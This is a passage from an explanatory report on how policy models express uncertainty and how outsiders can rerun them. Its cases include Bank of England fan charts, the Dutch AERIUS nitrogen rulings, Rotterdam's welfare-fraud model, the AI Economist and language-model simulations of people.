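| Most cases are mild | Severe cases dominate | +8.1% | +31,100 |

If the modellers had assumed permanent immunity and varied only the transmission rate, their range would not have included the effect of fading immunity, however many times they ran the program. The table also shows that immunity has the largest effect on the peak, which a hospital planner would care about, while severity has the largest effect on deaths.

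### How to score a range afterwards

A ministry that logs its ranges before the results are known can later check how accurate they were. The simplest measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside their ranges. Out of many 80% ranges, about 80% should contain the outcome. If only half of them do, the ministry has been overconfident.

Coverage alone is easy to cheat. The new subsidy cannot cost more than 48 million, so a range of 0 to 48 million would always be right. The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses:

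score = width of the range + (2 ÷ *α*) × distance by which the outcome missed it

Here *α* is the probability left outside the range, which is 0.2 for an 80% range. Each million euros by which the result misses that range therefore adds 10 points to the score. Lower scores are better. The table compares three invented ranges for two possible results: take-up of 70%, which costs 33.6 million euros, and take-up of 74%, which costs 35.52 million.

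| Published 80% range (million euros) | Score if the cost is 33.6 | Score if the cost is 35.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 33.0 to 34.2 | 1.2 | 14.4 |
| 31.2 to 38.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 0 to 48 | 48 | 48 |

The narrow range scores best if it is right but is heavily penalised if it is wrong. The useless range scores worst in both cases.

One winter is little evidence, though, and a yearly subsidy gives only ten results in a decade. Even if a forecaster's 80% ranges are well calibrated, there is about a 12% chance that four or more of the ten results will fall outside them, assuming the misses are independent. A ministry would learn faster whether its ranges are reliable by pooling those from all its models.

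The estimated saving is harder to check than the estimated cost. Once the ministry adopts the new rule, it can observe what that rule costs but not what the old rule would have cost in the same winter. It could keep the old rule in a few randomly chosen towns for comparison, but households there might object to being left out.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England has one of the longest public records of uncertainty ranges. From the 1990s it published fan charts, which show a forecast as a line surrounded by shaded bands that widen into the future. The bands show the probability that inflation, growth or unemployment will fall within a given distance of the line.

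*Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) scored the old charts. The inflation charts were relatively well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities roughly matched how often the outcomes occurred. The growth charts were less well calibrated. A statistical method that estimates the range directly from economic data did better in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes.

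Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, nevertheless recommended abolishing the charts. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) explains that the Bank started from the errors in its own forecasts since 2004, with less weight on those from 2020. This is a sensible first step, because past errors include every kind of mistake the Bank has made, whether from the data, the model or an unexpected event. But the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, then used its own judgement to widen, narrow or tilt the fan. Bernanke found little or no explicit basis in data for these adjustments and concluded that they conveyed "a false sense of precision".

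The committee also failed to adjust the charts consistently with each other. If it sees a greater risk of high inflation, it should normally adjust the ranges for unemployment and growth as well. Bernanke thought making them consistent would take hundreds of simulations and was not practical. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed found the charts of little use for communication.

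In their place, Bernanke suggested a regular section on uncertainty, with the Bank's record of past errors, an analysis of recent ones and a discussion of the main risks. He also wanted more scenarios, which show what would happen under different assumptions. The Bank committed to acting on all 12 of his recommendations.

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for April set out three scenarios and no central forecast because the conflict in the Middle East had made energy prices very uncertain. In his speech *Central reservations*, Alan Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, points out that the scenarios varied both the size of the energy shock and how strongly wages and other prices would respond to it. Three settings for each give nine combinations, but the Bank had published only the three in which both rose together. Readers therefore could not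 tell how much of the difference between scenarios came from the size of the shock and how much from the response. Taylor charted all nine combinations in the speech.

Taylor also defends the fan chart. He accepts that the Bank built it imperfectly, but argues that scenarios cannot provide a probability distribution and that removing the chart does not remove the uncertainty.

Taylor's argument is stronger for anyone who wants to hold a forecaster to account. Nobody can calculate the coverage of three scenarios that have no probabilities attached, and if inflation follows none of them, nothing the Bank stated was wrong. Bernanke criticised the Bank for not explaining its adjustments, which it could have fixed by publishing a reason for each one. Taylor suggests adding guidance on how probable the scenarios are.

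By autumn the Bank of England had returned to giving a main forecast. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November forecasts that inflation will rise to around 5% by the middle of 2027 and then fall at a speed that depends on energy prices, wages and demand.

The Bank's record also shows the main danger of basing ranges on past errors, which is that a range drawn from calm years can badly mislead anyone who relies on it later. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) puts the typical error in its one-year-ahead inflation forecasts at 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 and 3.7 points in 2022–25. If errors were normally distributed, a 90% range based only on the earlier period would have extended about one point either side of the forecast. The typical later error was almost four times that. Other forecasters did no better, and *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) likewise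 found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate compared with common benchmarks.

### How officials and the public react to ranges

A well-made range is of little use if officials ignore it. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested this on 400 people, mostly at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank or at workshops they ran. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff.

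In the main experiment, participants estimated how much a hypothetical programme would raise school enrolment by spreading probability across a set of possible effects. They then saw two invented study results and estimated again. The results came with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one or none, chosen at random.

A rational reader should give precise results more weight. In the standard formula, known as Bayesian updating, the weight on a new result is

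weight = variance of the reader's belief ÷ (variance of the belief + variance of the new result)

Suppose an official expects an effect of 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study then reports 4. If the study's standard deviation is 0.5, the weight on the study's estimate is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the official should expect 3.6. If the study's standard deviation is 2, the weight is 0.2 and the official should expect 2.4.

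The participants distinguished too little between precise and imprecise results, which Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect. They also ended up overconfident, and their 95% intervals for the true effect were 31% narrower than they should have been. They responded more to good news than to bad, and the two biases together could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% too large. Researchers were not significantly less biased than policymakers, so technical training may not be enough to fix this.

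The participants were interested in evidence, they were not paid for accuracy, and the programme was imaginary. Officials with a budget at stake might read more carefully or look for the figure that suits them.

People responded more to precision when they saw a study's sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. In another test, adding the range that contains the middle half of the results also helped. Reporting sample size does not transfer well to simulations, because 10,000 runs of a ministry's subsidy model contain no more information about households than the assumptions that went into them. The ministry might do better to report, for example, that the new rule costs more than the old one in a third of the runs, though Vivalt and Coville did not test that format.

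Officials sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) reports five experiments on the question. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, people who saw uncertainty expressed in numbers became less confident in the figure, as they should, but did not lose trust in its source. The results are a good reason to publish ranges for ordinary statistics, but they are weaker evidence about disputed policies, because opponents will use the unfavourable end of the range to attack the whole recommendation.

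### Wrong models and ready-made excuses

A range also misleads when every run contains the same mistake. Suppose a programming error in the subsidy model applies the new income limit to the wrong year, so the model counts 80,000 qualifying households when 85,000 will qualify. For take-up between 65% and 80%, the ministry has published a cost of 31.2 to 38.4 million euros, but the true cost is about 33.2 to 40.8 million. The take-up rate at which the advice reverses falls from 72.9% to 68.6%, so the new rule loses money even at the ministry's preferred take-up of 70%. Running the program more times would not correct the range, because every run would repeat the error. To find it, someone has to check the code, compare the result with a separately built model or test the model against real claims.

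Language models that simulate households create a similar risk, since they may share a bias that more runs would not reveal.

Wide ranges can excuse almost any outcome. If the subsidy costs 31.5 million, the ministry can claim a saving, and if it costs 38 million, the ministry can point out that the result was within its range. Before the decision, a minister can also promise savings of "up to 3.8 million" without mentioning the other end of the range. Publishing the chance of a loss makes both tactics harder. Very wide ranges also hurt the forecaster's reputation if someone calculates the interval score, which penalises width.

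Forecasters can also excuse a wrong prediction if it depended on stated conditions. Taylor describes every conditional forecast as a "what-if" exercise that has no reason to match reality if the conditions don't occur. Sometimes the forecasters don't believe the conditions will occur. Bernanke recounts that in February 2021 the Bank projected high unemployment because its rules required it to assume that the government's furlough scheme, which paid the wages of idle workers, would end on schedule. Most people expected the government to extend it. A range around such a projection has the wrong centre, even if the Bank calculates its width carefully.

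A claim that unforeseen shocks caused a forecast error can be tested by re-running the model with the actual data. UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight percentage points above the Bank of England's mid-2021 forecasts. Bank staff re-ran their 2021 models with the energy prices that followed, which accounted for about half of the error. Other global factors explained most of the rest. The exercise could not fully explain why inflation then stayed high for so long, which suggests a fault in the models or in the Bank's understanding of wages and prices.

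The energy figure is the stronger part of this defence because it came from running the old models with new inputs. But staff estimated some of the effect of global prices after they knew how large an error they had to explain. The Bank has published the code and data for its statistical evaluation, so outsiders can at least check how large the errors were.

The heating ministry could not run even the first kind of test. If the subsidy goes over budget and the ministry blames a harsh winter, nobody can rerun the old model with the real temperatures, because it has no weather input. The modellers would have to add one and log that version before the winter began.

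## Running a government's model again

If the tenants' association in the subsidy example can obtain the model, it can run it to test the ministry's estimate before the minister decides, without waiting for the winter's bills. What the association can learn depends on how much it changes from the ministry's run.

### Reproduction, replay and changes of structure

Running the model again with the ministry's own code and inputs should return 33.6 million euros. A different result would suggest another version of the program, an undisclosed setting or a copying error. As with CovidSim, the same result would confirm where the published figure came from, but not that the inputs are right.

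In a replay, the association chooses the inputs. If it raises take-up to 75%, the program calculates 60,000 claims instead of 56,000 and a cost of 36.0 million, 1.0 million more than today. The ministry can question the association's evidence for 75%, but it can hardly dispute a calculation made by its own program.

Some assumptions are built into a model's structure and can't be tested by changing an input. The ministry's program applies a single take-up rate to every eligible household. But perhaps the 20,000 households that would lose eligibility claim at a rate of only 50%, while the other 80,000 claim at 75%. Together they would still make 70,000 claims, as now, so the current total is consistent with either assumption. To test this, the association has to rewrite the program to treat the two groups separately.

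| Invented heating subsidy | Ministry's run | Replay at 75% take-up | Changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households paid under the new rule | 56,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Cost (million euros) | 33.6 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Compared with the present 35.0 million | Saving of 1.4 million | Extra cost of 1.0 million | Extra cost of 1.0 million |
| Households that start claiming | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Recipients who lose 500 euros | 14,000 | 14,000 | 10,000 |

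Both of the association's versions cost 36.0 million, but for different reasons. In the replay, the higher payment attracts 4,000 new claimants. In the version with the changed structure, nobody's behaviour changes, but the ministry has misjudged who claims now. A trial of the higher payment would test the first explanation, and a breakdown of current claims by income, which the ministry probably already has, would test the second.

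The program outputs only the cost, so it doesn't show what happens to households. In all three versions, 20,000 households lose their eligibility, including 14,000 current recipients if take-up is 70% in every group. The new rule looks worse for the ministry's budget in the replay, but the extra 1.0 million all goes to households. An association that cares mainly about the 14,000 should therefore ask for results by group as well as the total.

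Rerunning a model cannot settle a dispute over a policy's objective, which is for a minister or a parliament to decide, but it can show them beforehand how many households would lose out.

### What an outsider needs

A published program is rarely enough for someone to run the model again.

| Requirement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Code, in the version that produced the figure | A later version gives a different result |
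| Data, or a safe substitute | The program has no households to apply the rule to |
| Parameters | Values such as the 70% are in a separate file that nobody published |
| Random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random draws) | Two correct runs differ slightly, and nobody can tell chance from error |
| Software environment | The code needs an old library or a paid licence |
| Documentation | The outsider misreads a unit or a file format |
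| Computing power | A large model takes too long on an ordinary computer |
| Time before the decision | The result arrives after the rule is in force |

Dutch judges have dealt with several of these requirements in noise disputes. Benhadi (2017), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, describes a 2015 case about a ring road in Groningen. The minister admitted that an expert could not check or reproduce the noise study from the published maps, because the model's coordinates were missing, but argued that the objectors' expert could have made an appointment to see them. The court held that the minister had to provide the data without being asked, as an annex or online, or at least state where people could inspect them.

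In a similar case a year later, the authority handed over the missing data during the proceedings, and the objector had two weeks to respond. The court then disregarded the defect. Two weeks may be enough for a noise expert with the right software, but not for a resident who first has to find such an expert.

Software licences can also be an obstacle. Benhadi points out that some municipalities let people download the noise model behind a zoning plan, but that opening it requires a commercial program. Residents have to buy a licence or hire someone who has one.

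In Tilburg University's *Algorithmic government*, the law professor Jurgen Goossens points out that if a model keeps learning, storing every past state for a court to examine could take a lot of space.

### The Dutch nitrogen calculator

The best-known Dutch dispute of this kind concerns AERIUS, the software that calculates how much nitrogen a farm, road or factory deposits on protected natural areas. Nitrogen, much of it from livestock, damages habitats such as peat bogs. In 2015 the government introduced the Programma Aanpak Stikstof (PAS), which was meant to protect these areas while still allowing new building and farming.

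A farmer entered a plan in AERIUS, which calculated how many moles of nitrogen it would add to each hectare of protected habitat a year (a mole of nitrogen weighs 14 grams). The farmer needed no permission for up to 0.05 moles. A notification was usually enough for between 0.05 and 1 mole. Anything above that required a permit, which officials could grant if the addition fitted within the amount that ministers had set aside.

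The room for extra nitrogen came from a forecast that total nitrogen would fall. So although each permit was a decision on a single case, it depended on a model's estimate of how much extra nitrogen the country could allow, which was close to a policy recommendation.

The Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, a volunteer group that looks after peat bogs in the southern Netherlands, appealed against six farm permits. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, explain that Dutch administrative courts generally cannot hear direct challenges to general rules, but can examine a rule when they judge a decision based on it. The group could therefore dispute the forecast by appealing against the permits.

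On 17 May 2017, the Dutch Council of State (Raad van State), the country's highest general administrative court, warned in *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* that partly automated decisions can become a "black box" for people who want to challenge them, which puts those people at a disadvantage in court. To prevent this, ministers had to publish their choices, data and assumptions in full, in time and without being asked. Outsiders had to be able to assess this material, or have an expert assess it, and dispute it with reasons.

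The court then applied this standard to the programme and found gaps in much of what the group had questioned.

| What the programme assumed | What outsiders could not find out |
|---|---|
| Existing trends would provide 315 of the 385 moles by which yearly nitrogen per hectare would fall between 2012 and 2030 | How the forecast allowed for measurements in which ammonia in the air had not fallen since 2000 |
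| Assuming economic growth of 2.5% a year left a buffer against setbacks | What growth ministers really expected, and so how big the buffer was |
| Farms that closed would free up room for others | Where the percentage of closures in each province came from |
| Additions below 0.05 moles needed no permission | The calculations behind that threshold |
| The reserve could absorb growth that old permits already allowed | How much of that permitted growth farms had not yet used |

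AERIUS was free to use online and came with 190 factsheets, so the problem was not a lack of software or documentation. As Benhadi notes, the argument was about what officials had put into it. A farmer could exactly reproduce the calculation for one barn, but nobody outside government could check whether there was room for the barn's nitrogen emissions.

The court told ministers to justify the forecast's assumptions, but it did not find that the forecast was wrong. It thought ministers could probably repair the defects, and it refused to suspend the permits in the meantime. It also asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the programme was compatible with EU nature law. About 200 similar cases were already waiting for the answer.

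### What courts and farmers did with the ruling

The programme ultimately failed on the legal question, and nobody had to run AERIUS again to win that argument. After the European court's answer, the Council of State ruled in May 2019 that officials could not grant permits based on future improvements that were not yet certain. Two months later it annulled the plan to widen Utrecht's ring road. It had put that case on hold because of the questions about the programme, according to Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201701683/6/R3* (2019).

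The duty to publish continued after the programme ended, though a second AERIUS ruling in July 2018 narrowed it. According to Verboeket and van den Brink, an authority must disclose the inputs specific to a decision on its own initiative, or at least explain its choices about them. It need not publish the whole standard dataset, but it must provide the data someone needs for an appeal, which that person should specify where possible. This saves officials a good deal of work but favours challengers who already know which data to ask for.

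Farmers made the most determined attempt to rerun the model. The Mesdag Zuivelfonds, a dairy fund, suspected errors in OPS, the part of AERIUS that calculates how nitrogen spreads through the air and settles. OPS belongs to the National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM). According to Pig Business' *Als het niet met vriendelijke vragen kan, dan maar via de rechter*, the fund complained that RIVM saw no need for outside scientists to examine the model's inner workings.

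RIVM released the source code in November 2019. A minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the download included weather and land-use data but not the emission data, which describe how much each source gives off. The fund and another foundation sued for the emission data. The judge left the decision to the state, according to Melkvee's *RIVM mag bepalen of stikstofcijfers openbaar moeten worden*. The data nevertheless became available on 7 January 2020. Rotgers and Zijlstra, who re-analysed the nitrogen policy, write that the emission data and the source code made it possible to test the basis for the policy.

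The release contained about 700,000 files. Pluimveeweb's *Eind deze week eerste beeld uit stikstofgegevens RIVM* reports that the fund hired specialists, including an American statistician, and that its chairman promised first conclusions within days but expected a full analysis to take weeks. Melkvee's *Mesdagfonds en Stikstofclaim verwachten dat vragen beantwoord kunnen worden* reports that one of the researchers found the data easy to work with because they were detailed enough and came with instructions.

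The Mesdag Zuivelfonds presented its results at a press conference, and they did not match RIVM's. By the fund's account, its researchers published their inputs, runs and outputs straight away, and an RIVM employee who examined them found the cause. The OPS model apparently could not handle input files that contained several substances at once. The fund calls this a bug, but it could equally be a restriction that the instructions should have mentioned. Either way, the mistake came to light quickly because the fund's researchers had made their own work reproducible.

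Other criticisms concern the model's structure or purpose. In 2020 a government advisory committee found the science behind the AERIUS permit calculator adequate but judged the calculator unfit for its purpose, because the policy required more local detail than the science could support. Rerunning the calculator would not reveal this problem, since it returns the same precise figure every time. RIVM had earlier reported that AERIUS worked correctly and showed no unexplained differences from RIVM's other systems, but those systems could share the same weakness.

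Outsiders who build an alternative also depend on the owner to adopt it. A member of parliament recently asked for changes to the part of OPS that calculates how gases settle, after field research in a dune area. The minister told the Tweede Kamer that this was for RIVM to decide. Outsiders may lack current data too. RIVM (2026) found the assumptions in an outside firm's nitrogen scenarios plausible, but some results were too low because the firm did not have the latest figures.

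### Open tax and benefit models

A challenger who cannot get the ministry's model can sometimes use another one. Several microsimulation models, which apply tax and benefit rules to each household in a sample and add up the results, are open to outsiders. The European Commission's research centre maintains EUROMOD, which covers EU countries. The University of Essex runs UKMOD, a British counterpart. OpenFisca, which began in the French government, turns tax and benefit law into open-source code. PolicyEngine, a non-profit organisation, lets people use models of the American and British systems through a website.

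Researchers, think tanks and campaigners use such models to publish their own estimates of a budget or a proposed reform. France's National Assembly offers its members LexImpact, a service based on OpenFisca that lets them estimate the effect of an amendment. Opposition members can therefore get figures that do not come from the finance ministry while they can still change the law.

A separate model can reveal an error that every run of the official model would repeat, which a reproduction or replay of the official estimate cannot do. But the two models' estimates may also differ because of the household survey, the year of the data or the treatment of take-up. A model that assumed everyone entitled to the heating subsidy claims it would estimate the cost of the present rule at 50 million euros and the new one at 48 million. The saving would be 2.0 million instead of the official model's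 1.4 million, although both models applied both rules correctly.

The code is also easier to share than the data. Anyone can download EUROMOD, but it runs on confidential survey data from real households, which researchers have to apply to use. Organisations without a research department may therefore have to rely on a website's ready-made options.

### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to award grades. Teachers predicted each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger groups, the model used the rankings but not the predicted grades. It calculated how many of each grade a school should receive, based mainly on the school's past results and its pupils' earlier attainment, then assigned the grades in rank order. An excellent pupil at a school that had rarely had top grades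 could therefore miss out on one. For very small groups, which were more common in private schools, the model used the teachers' predictions, and these tended to be generous.

A-level results came out on 13 August. About 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers had predicted. Ofqual published its technical report, over 300 pages long, on the same day. It had consulted on the principles in the spring, but it published the details too late for anyone to test them before universities began to act on the grades.

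Statisticians could have used some of the report's material earlier. Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 results, for example, but teachers had not ranked pupils that year, so the test ranked them by their actual exam marks. This made the model look more accurate than it could be with teachers' rankings. The Royal Statistical Society had offered two experts in April, but they did not take part because Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement that the society considered too restrictive.

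Earlier access might have led to better treatment of small groups, but it would not have settled the main argument, which was about the model's objective. Ofqual had been told to keep national results roughly in line with previous years, while pupils thought their grades should reflect their own work. After four days of protest, and without anyone having run the model again, the government made a political decision to drop the model's grades wherever the teachers' were higher.

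### Welfare-fraud models in Rotterdam and France

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model used 500 decision trees to turn 315 pieces of information about each person into a score between 0 and 1. Officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year on average. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* explains how the non-profit newsroom obtained the model and ran it again.

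The journalists requested similar material from dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam gave them the model itself, after nearly two years. The city provided the source code, a list of variables, its own performance tests and finally the trained model, but withheld the personal data. It sent charts of the data instead, and the file behind them turned out to contain the real records, without names. Feathers (2023) observes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

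For the central test, the journalists made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and reran the model on both with all else unchanged. Any difference in the scores had to come from that variable. They repeated the test for the other variables and for combinations of them.

| Copies compared | How much more often the model flagged the first |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.25 times |
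| Poor Dutch and good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 times |

This method separates the effect of a characteristic from the effects of others that tend to accompany it. In the real records, parents' share of the high scorers was almost 1.7 times their share of everyone scored. When the journalists changed only whether a person had a child, the ratio fell to 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other facts associated with parenthood, such as past relationships.

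The replay could not show whether the suspicion was justified. Lighthouse Reports did not have the outcomes of past investigations, so it could not compare how often the model wrongly flagged women and men. About half the people in the records had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample. Only 52 were under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880, so the model scored young people based on very few examples even though age was the most important factor in the score.

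Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had produced similar results. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city had already stopped using the model in 2021, after outside auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of the data could produce biased results. The journalists' work therefore came too late to spare anyone an investigation, though it could influence the replacement the city was designing. Officials could have run much the same test years earlier using a script already in the city's code, which checked whether certain groups were over-represented, but they never used it.

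In France, the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of two older versions of the family-benefits agency's fraud model, which covers 13 million households. In 2023 it published the code and calculated scores for typical claimants. Low income, unemployment and receipt of minimum-income benefits all raised a person's score. The agency had refused to release the version then in use, saying fraudsters could exploit it. It could also answer criticism of the old versions by pointing out that it no longer used them. Campaigners took the dispute to France's highest administrative court in 2024.

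### Confidential data, gaming and unequal expertise

Agencies have good reasons not to publish the records of welfare claimants. One alternative is synthetic data, invented records with the same general patterns as the real ones. In the Rotterdam project, the journalists ran their tests on both kinds, and the results were mostly similar. In both, changing a person's sex from male to female raised the score. But when the journalists simply compared men and women, the model flagged women more often in the real records and men slightly more often in the synthetic ones. Synthetic data may therefore be good enough to test how changing one input affects a model's score, but less reliable for estimating how many people in each group the model flags.

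The agency could instead keep the real data and run the outsider's version itself. The tenants' association would send in its 75% or its rewritten program, and the ministry would return totals for each income group, leaving out any group so small that its total might identify someone. It would be better for an independent body, such as an audit office, to run the test, since the association would otherwise have to trust its opponent to do it properly. Even totals have to be released carefully, as Rotterdam's charts showed.

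The fear that people will exploit a published model is more justified for some models than for others. A claimant who learned that Rotterdam's model gave younger people higher scores could not change their age, but one who learned that a particular kind of missing document triggered a check could supply a real or forged one. An agency could withhold the few inputs that people can easily fake and release the rest, or let an outside auditor test the current version in private.

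Gaming is less of a problem for general rules, because people are entitled to know the rule and plan around it. The Dutch nitrogen programme let a farmer try different barns in the AERIUS software until the result fell below the 1-mole limit. The software automatically lowered the limit to 0.05 moles in an area once only 5% of its reserve was left, to stop many small additions from using up too much room. This safeguard limited the total additions without requiring the calculation to be secret.

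Unequal expertise is harder to fix. The dairy fund could hire statisticians, while the volunteers in the peat bogs spent much of their time damming ditches and cutting down birches. In the volunteers' case, the Raad van State obtained a report from an independent, state-funded foundation that advises Dutch judges on environmental disputes. The report helped the volunteers succeed on a technical point, because the court relied on it for one of the defects, that nitrogen could rise near a particular nature area even if it fell nationally.

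Simpler tools can help too. Lighthouse Reports has published an interactive web app that reconstructs a Dutch welfare-fraud score. The heating ministry could likewise offer a web page where a tenant enters 75% for take-up and sees the cost rise to 36.0 million euros within a second. But if the page had only one box for take-up, the tenant could not enter 50% for one group of households and 75% for another. The tenant would need the code and someone who could rewrite it to do that.

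## Simulations with learning agents and language models

The simulation behind the heating subsidy has an input for take-up, so the tenants' association can change 70% to 75% and run it again. In some newer simulations, the simulated people learn how to behave by trial and error, or a language model decides what they do. They can react to a policy in ways the modellers did not foresee, but an outsider who disputes the reaction has no single number to change.

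### How the AI Economist learns a tax schedule

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built a small simulated economy in which workers and a government learn at the same time. Four workers move around a grid collecting wood and stone. They can sell these materials to each other or use one unit of each to build a house, which pays between 11.3 and 22.2 coins depending on the builder's skill. Everything they do takes effort. A worker's score falls with effort and rises with coins, though each extra coin adds less than the one before.

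The workers learn their strategies instead of following programmed ones. A neural network chooses their actions, and training makes the actions that raised a worker's score more likely. After many rounds, the less skilled workers typically gather materials and sell them, while the most skilled worker buys materials and builds.

A simulated planner sets the taxes. At the start of each of ten tax periods, it chooses a rate for every income bracket. At the end, the program collects the tax and shares it equally among the workers. The planner can observe incomes and trades but not skills. It also learns by trial and error, and training rewards it for raising this score:

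score = equality × total coins

Equality is 1 if all workers have the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. It is calculated from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Two invented outcomes show how the score works.

| Invented outcome | Coins held by the four workers | Total | Equality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low taxes | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100 | 0.67 | 67 |
| High taxes | 20, 22, 24, 26 | 92 | 0.93 | 85 |

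The planner would learn to choose the high taxes, even though the workers produce 8% less under them. Because the formula multiplies equality by output, a 1% gain in equality is worth as much as a 1% gain in output. Someone who cared mainly about the poorest worker would choose a different formula, and the method would work with that one too.

Training is unstable because every change in tax rates also changes which behaviour benefits workers most. In a second version of the work, *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) solved this by introducing effort costs gradually and taxes later. The workers first faced random tax rates, so they had learned to respond to a wide range of taxes before the planner began to optimise.

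### Results in simulation and with people

In the 2020 simulations, the learned taxes scored 16% higher than taxes set by the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which uses the distribution of incomes and how strongly earnings respond to tax. The learned schedule had a higher top rate and gave larger net subsidies to low earners. In the 2021 version, the improvement was 12% in one four-worker economy. The learned taxes in that version also matched Saez's rates in a much simpler economy where his formula is known to be optimal, which is good evidence that the learning method works.

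Zheng and colleagues then tested a learned schedule on people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid according to their results. Groups of four played the building game under four tax systems in random order. The researchers had to simplify the game for human players, so they removed trading and made moving and gathering free. They also divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three because people earned less than the simulated workers.

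In games with human players, the learned taxes scored about as well as Saez's on equality times output, so the 16% advantage did not carry over. They scored significantly better than all three alternatives on another measure that gives more weight to poorer players' welfare. The researchers excluded 14 of the 125 games because output was very low, often because of connection problems or a player who did not take part properly.

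Some people also blocked others from reaching materials or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not done. The researchers called the results encouraging but declined to endorse the tax schedule for real use. The 2021 version also warns against applying its conclusions to any real economy.

In a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) fitted a simulation to American data from the COVID-19 pandemic. Simulated states learned how strictly to restrict activity, while a simulated federal government learned how much to pay in subsidies. The researchers used simple formulas for these policies instead of large neural networks, so a reader can see how strongly each policy responds to, say, the vaccination rate. They also published the simulator's code.

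### What to keep when behaviour is learned

Code, data and documentation are not enough to replay a simulation like this, because the behaviour is in the trained networks.

| What the agency should keep | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|
| Reward formulas and weights for planner and workers | Which outcomes the training favoured |
| Training schedule | How effort costs and taxes were phased in, and which tax rates the workers experienced |
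| Random seeds | Whether another starting point leads to different advice |
| Results of all training runs, including abandoned ones | Whether the published schedule is typical or the best of many |
| Saved models of planner and workers | How the same agents behave under a different tax rate |

The abandoned runs matter because researchers have to choose among trained planners. Zheng and colleagues disclosed that they picked the planner for their test with people from a set that had matched or beaten the alternatives in simulation. A ministry should also keep the planners it rejects. Their advice could well differ from the chosen planner's, since Trott and colleagues note that this kind of training has few theoretical guarantees of finding an exact equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour.

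An outsider can quickly test a new tax rate with the saved worker agents, but the agents react sensibly only to rates similar to those used in training. They may also miss a tax dodge that only the new rate makes worthwhile. To test a different objective, or workers who dislike effort more, the outsider has to train the agents again. Training took one or two days for the pandemic simulation.

### Populations built from language models

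A language model can simulate people without this kind of training. In the simplest method, the modeller turns one person's survey answers into a short profile. For the heating subsidy, it might describe a 74-year-old retired widow who rents a flat and has an income of 19,000 euros. The model then answers, as that person, whether she would claim the subsidy. Repeating this for thousands of survey respondents gives a simulated population.

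In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used interviews to give a language model more detail about the people it simulated. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the model each transcript, and it then answered survey questions as that person. Its answers matched the person's real ones about 69% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the model was 85% as accurate as the people were at reproducing their own answers. This is impressive for opinions, but it does not show that the model would predict who fills in a subsidy form.

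A third method builds agents from public records. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) does this for governments, companies and other groups, using sources such as votes, lobbying disclosures and company filings, and tests whether the agents can predict which groups an AI policy would help or harm. Richer descriptions of the agents' interests improved two language models' predictions but made a third model's much worse. Adding labelled examples from earlier policies gave more consistent results.

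Many studies skip such tests. Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 simulations with language-model agents. In 15 of them, the researchers checked only whether the agents' behaviour looked plausible.

### A backtest on 48 policy decisions

An earlier version of the GPS-Bench system tried to predict 48 real decisions about AI rules from 2023 to 2025. Agents playing politicians, companies, the public and others reacted to a neutral description of each proposal, and the system estimated the probability of adoption. It was right on 37 of the 48, or 77%. Accuracy was 95% where the incentives were clear and 66% in harder cases. The scoring was fairly generous, because any probability between 25% and 75% counted as correct for a decision that was still pending or only partly adopted.

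A language model may also have read how these decisions ended. The researchers ran several checks for this.

| Check | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Eight invented places and proposals | 8 of 8 correct | The researchers decided what the correct answers were |
| Five real cases with the main incentive reversed | All 5 predictions reversed | Responding to incentives is not the same as predicting real politics |
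| Two rewordings of each real case by another model | Accuracy between 73% and 81% over the three wordings | A reworded case may still be recognisable |

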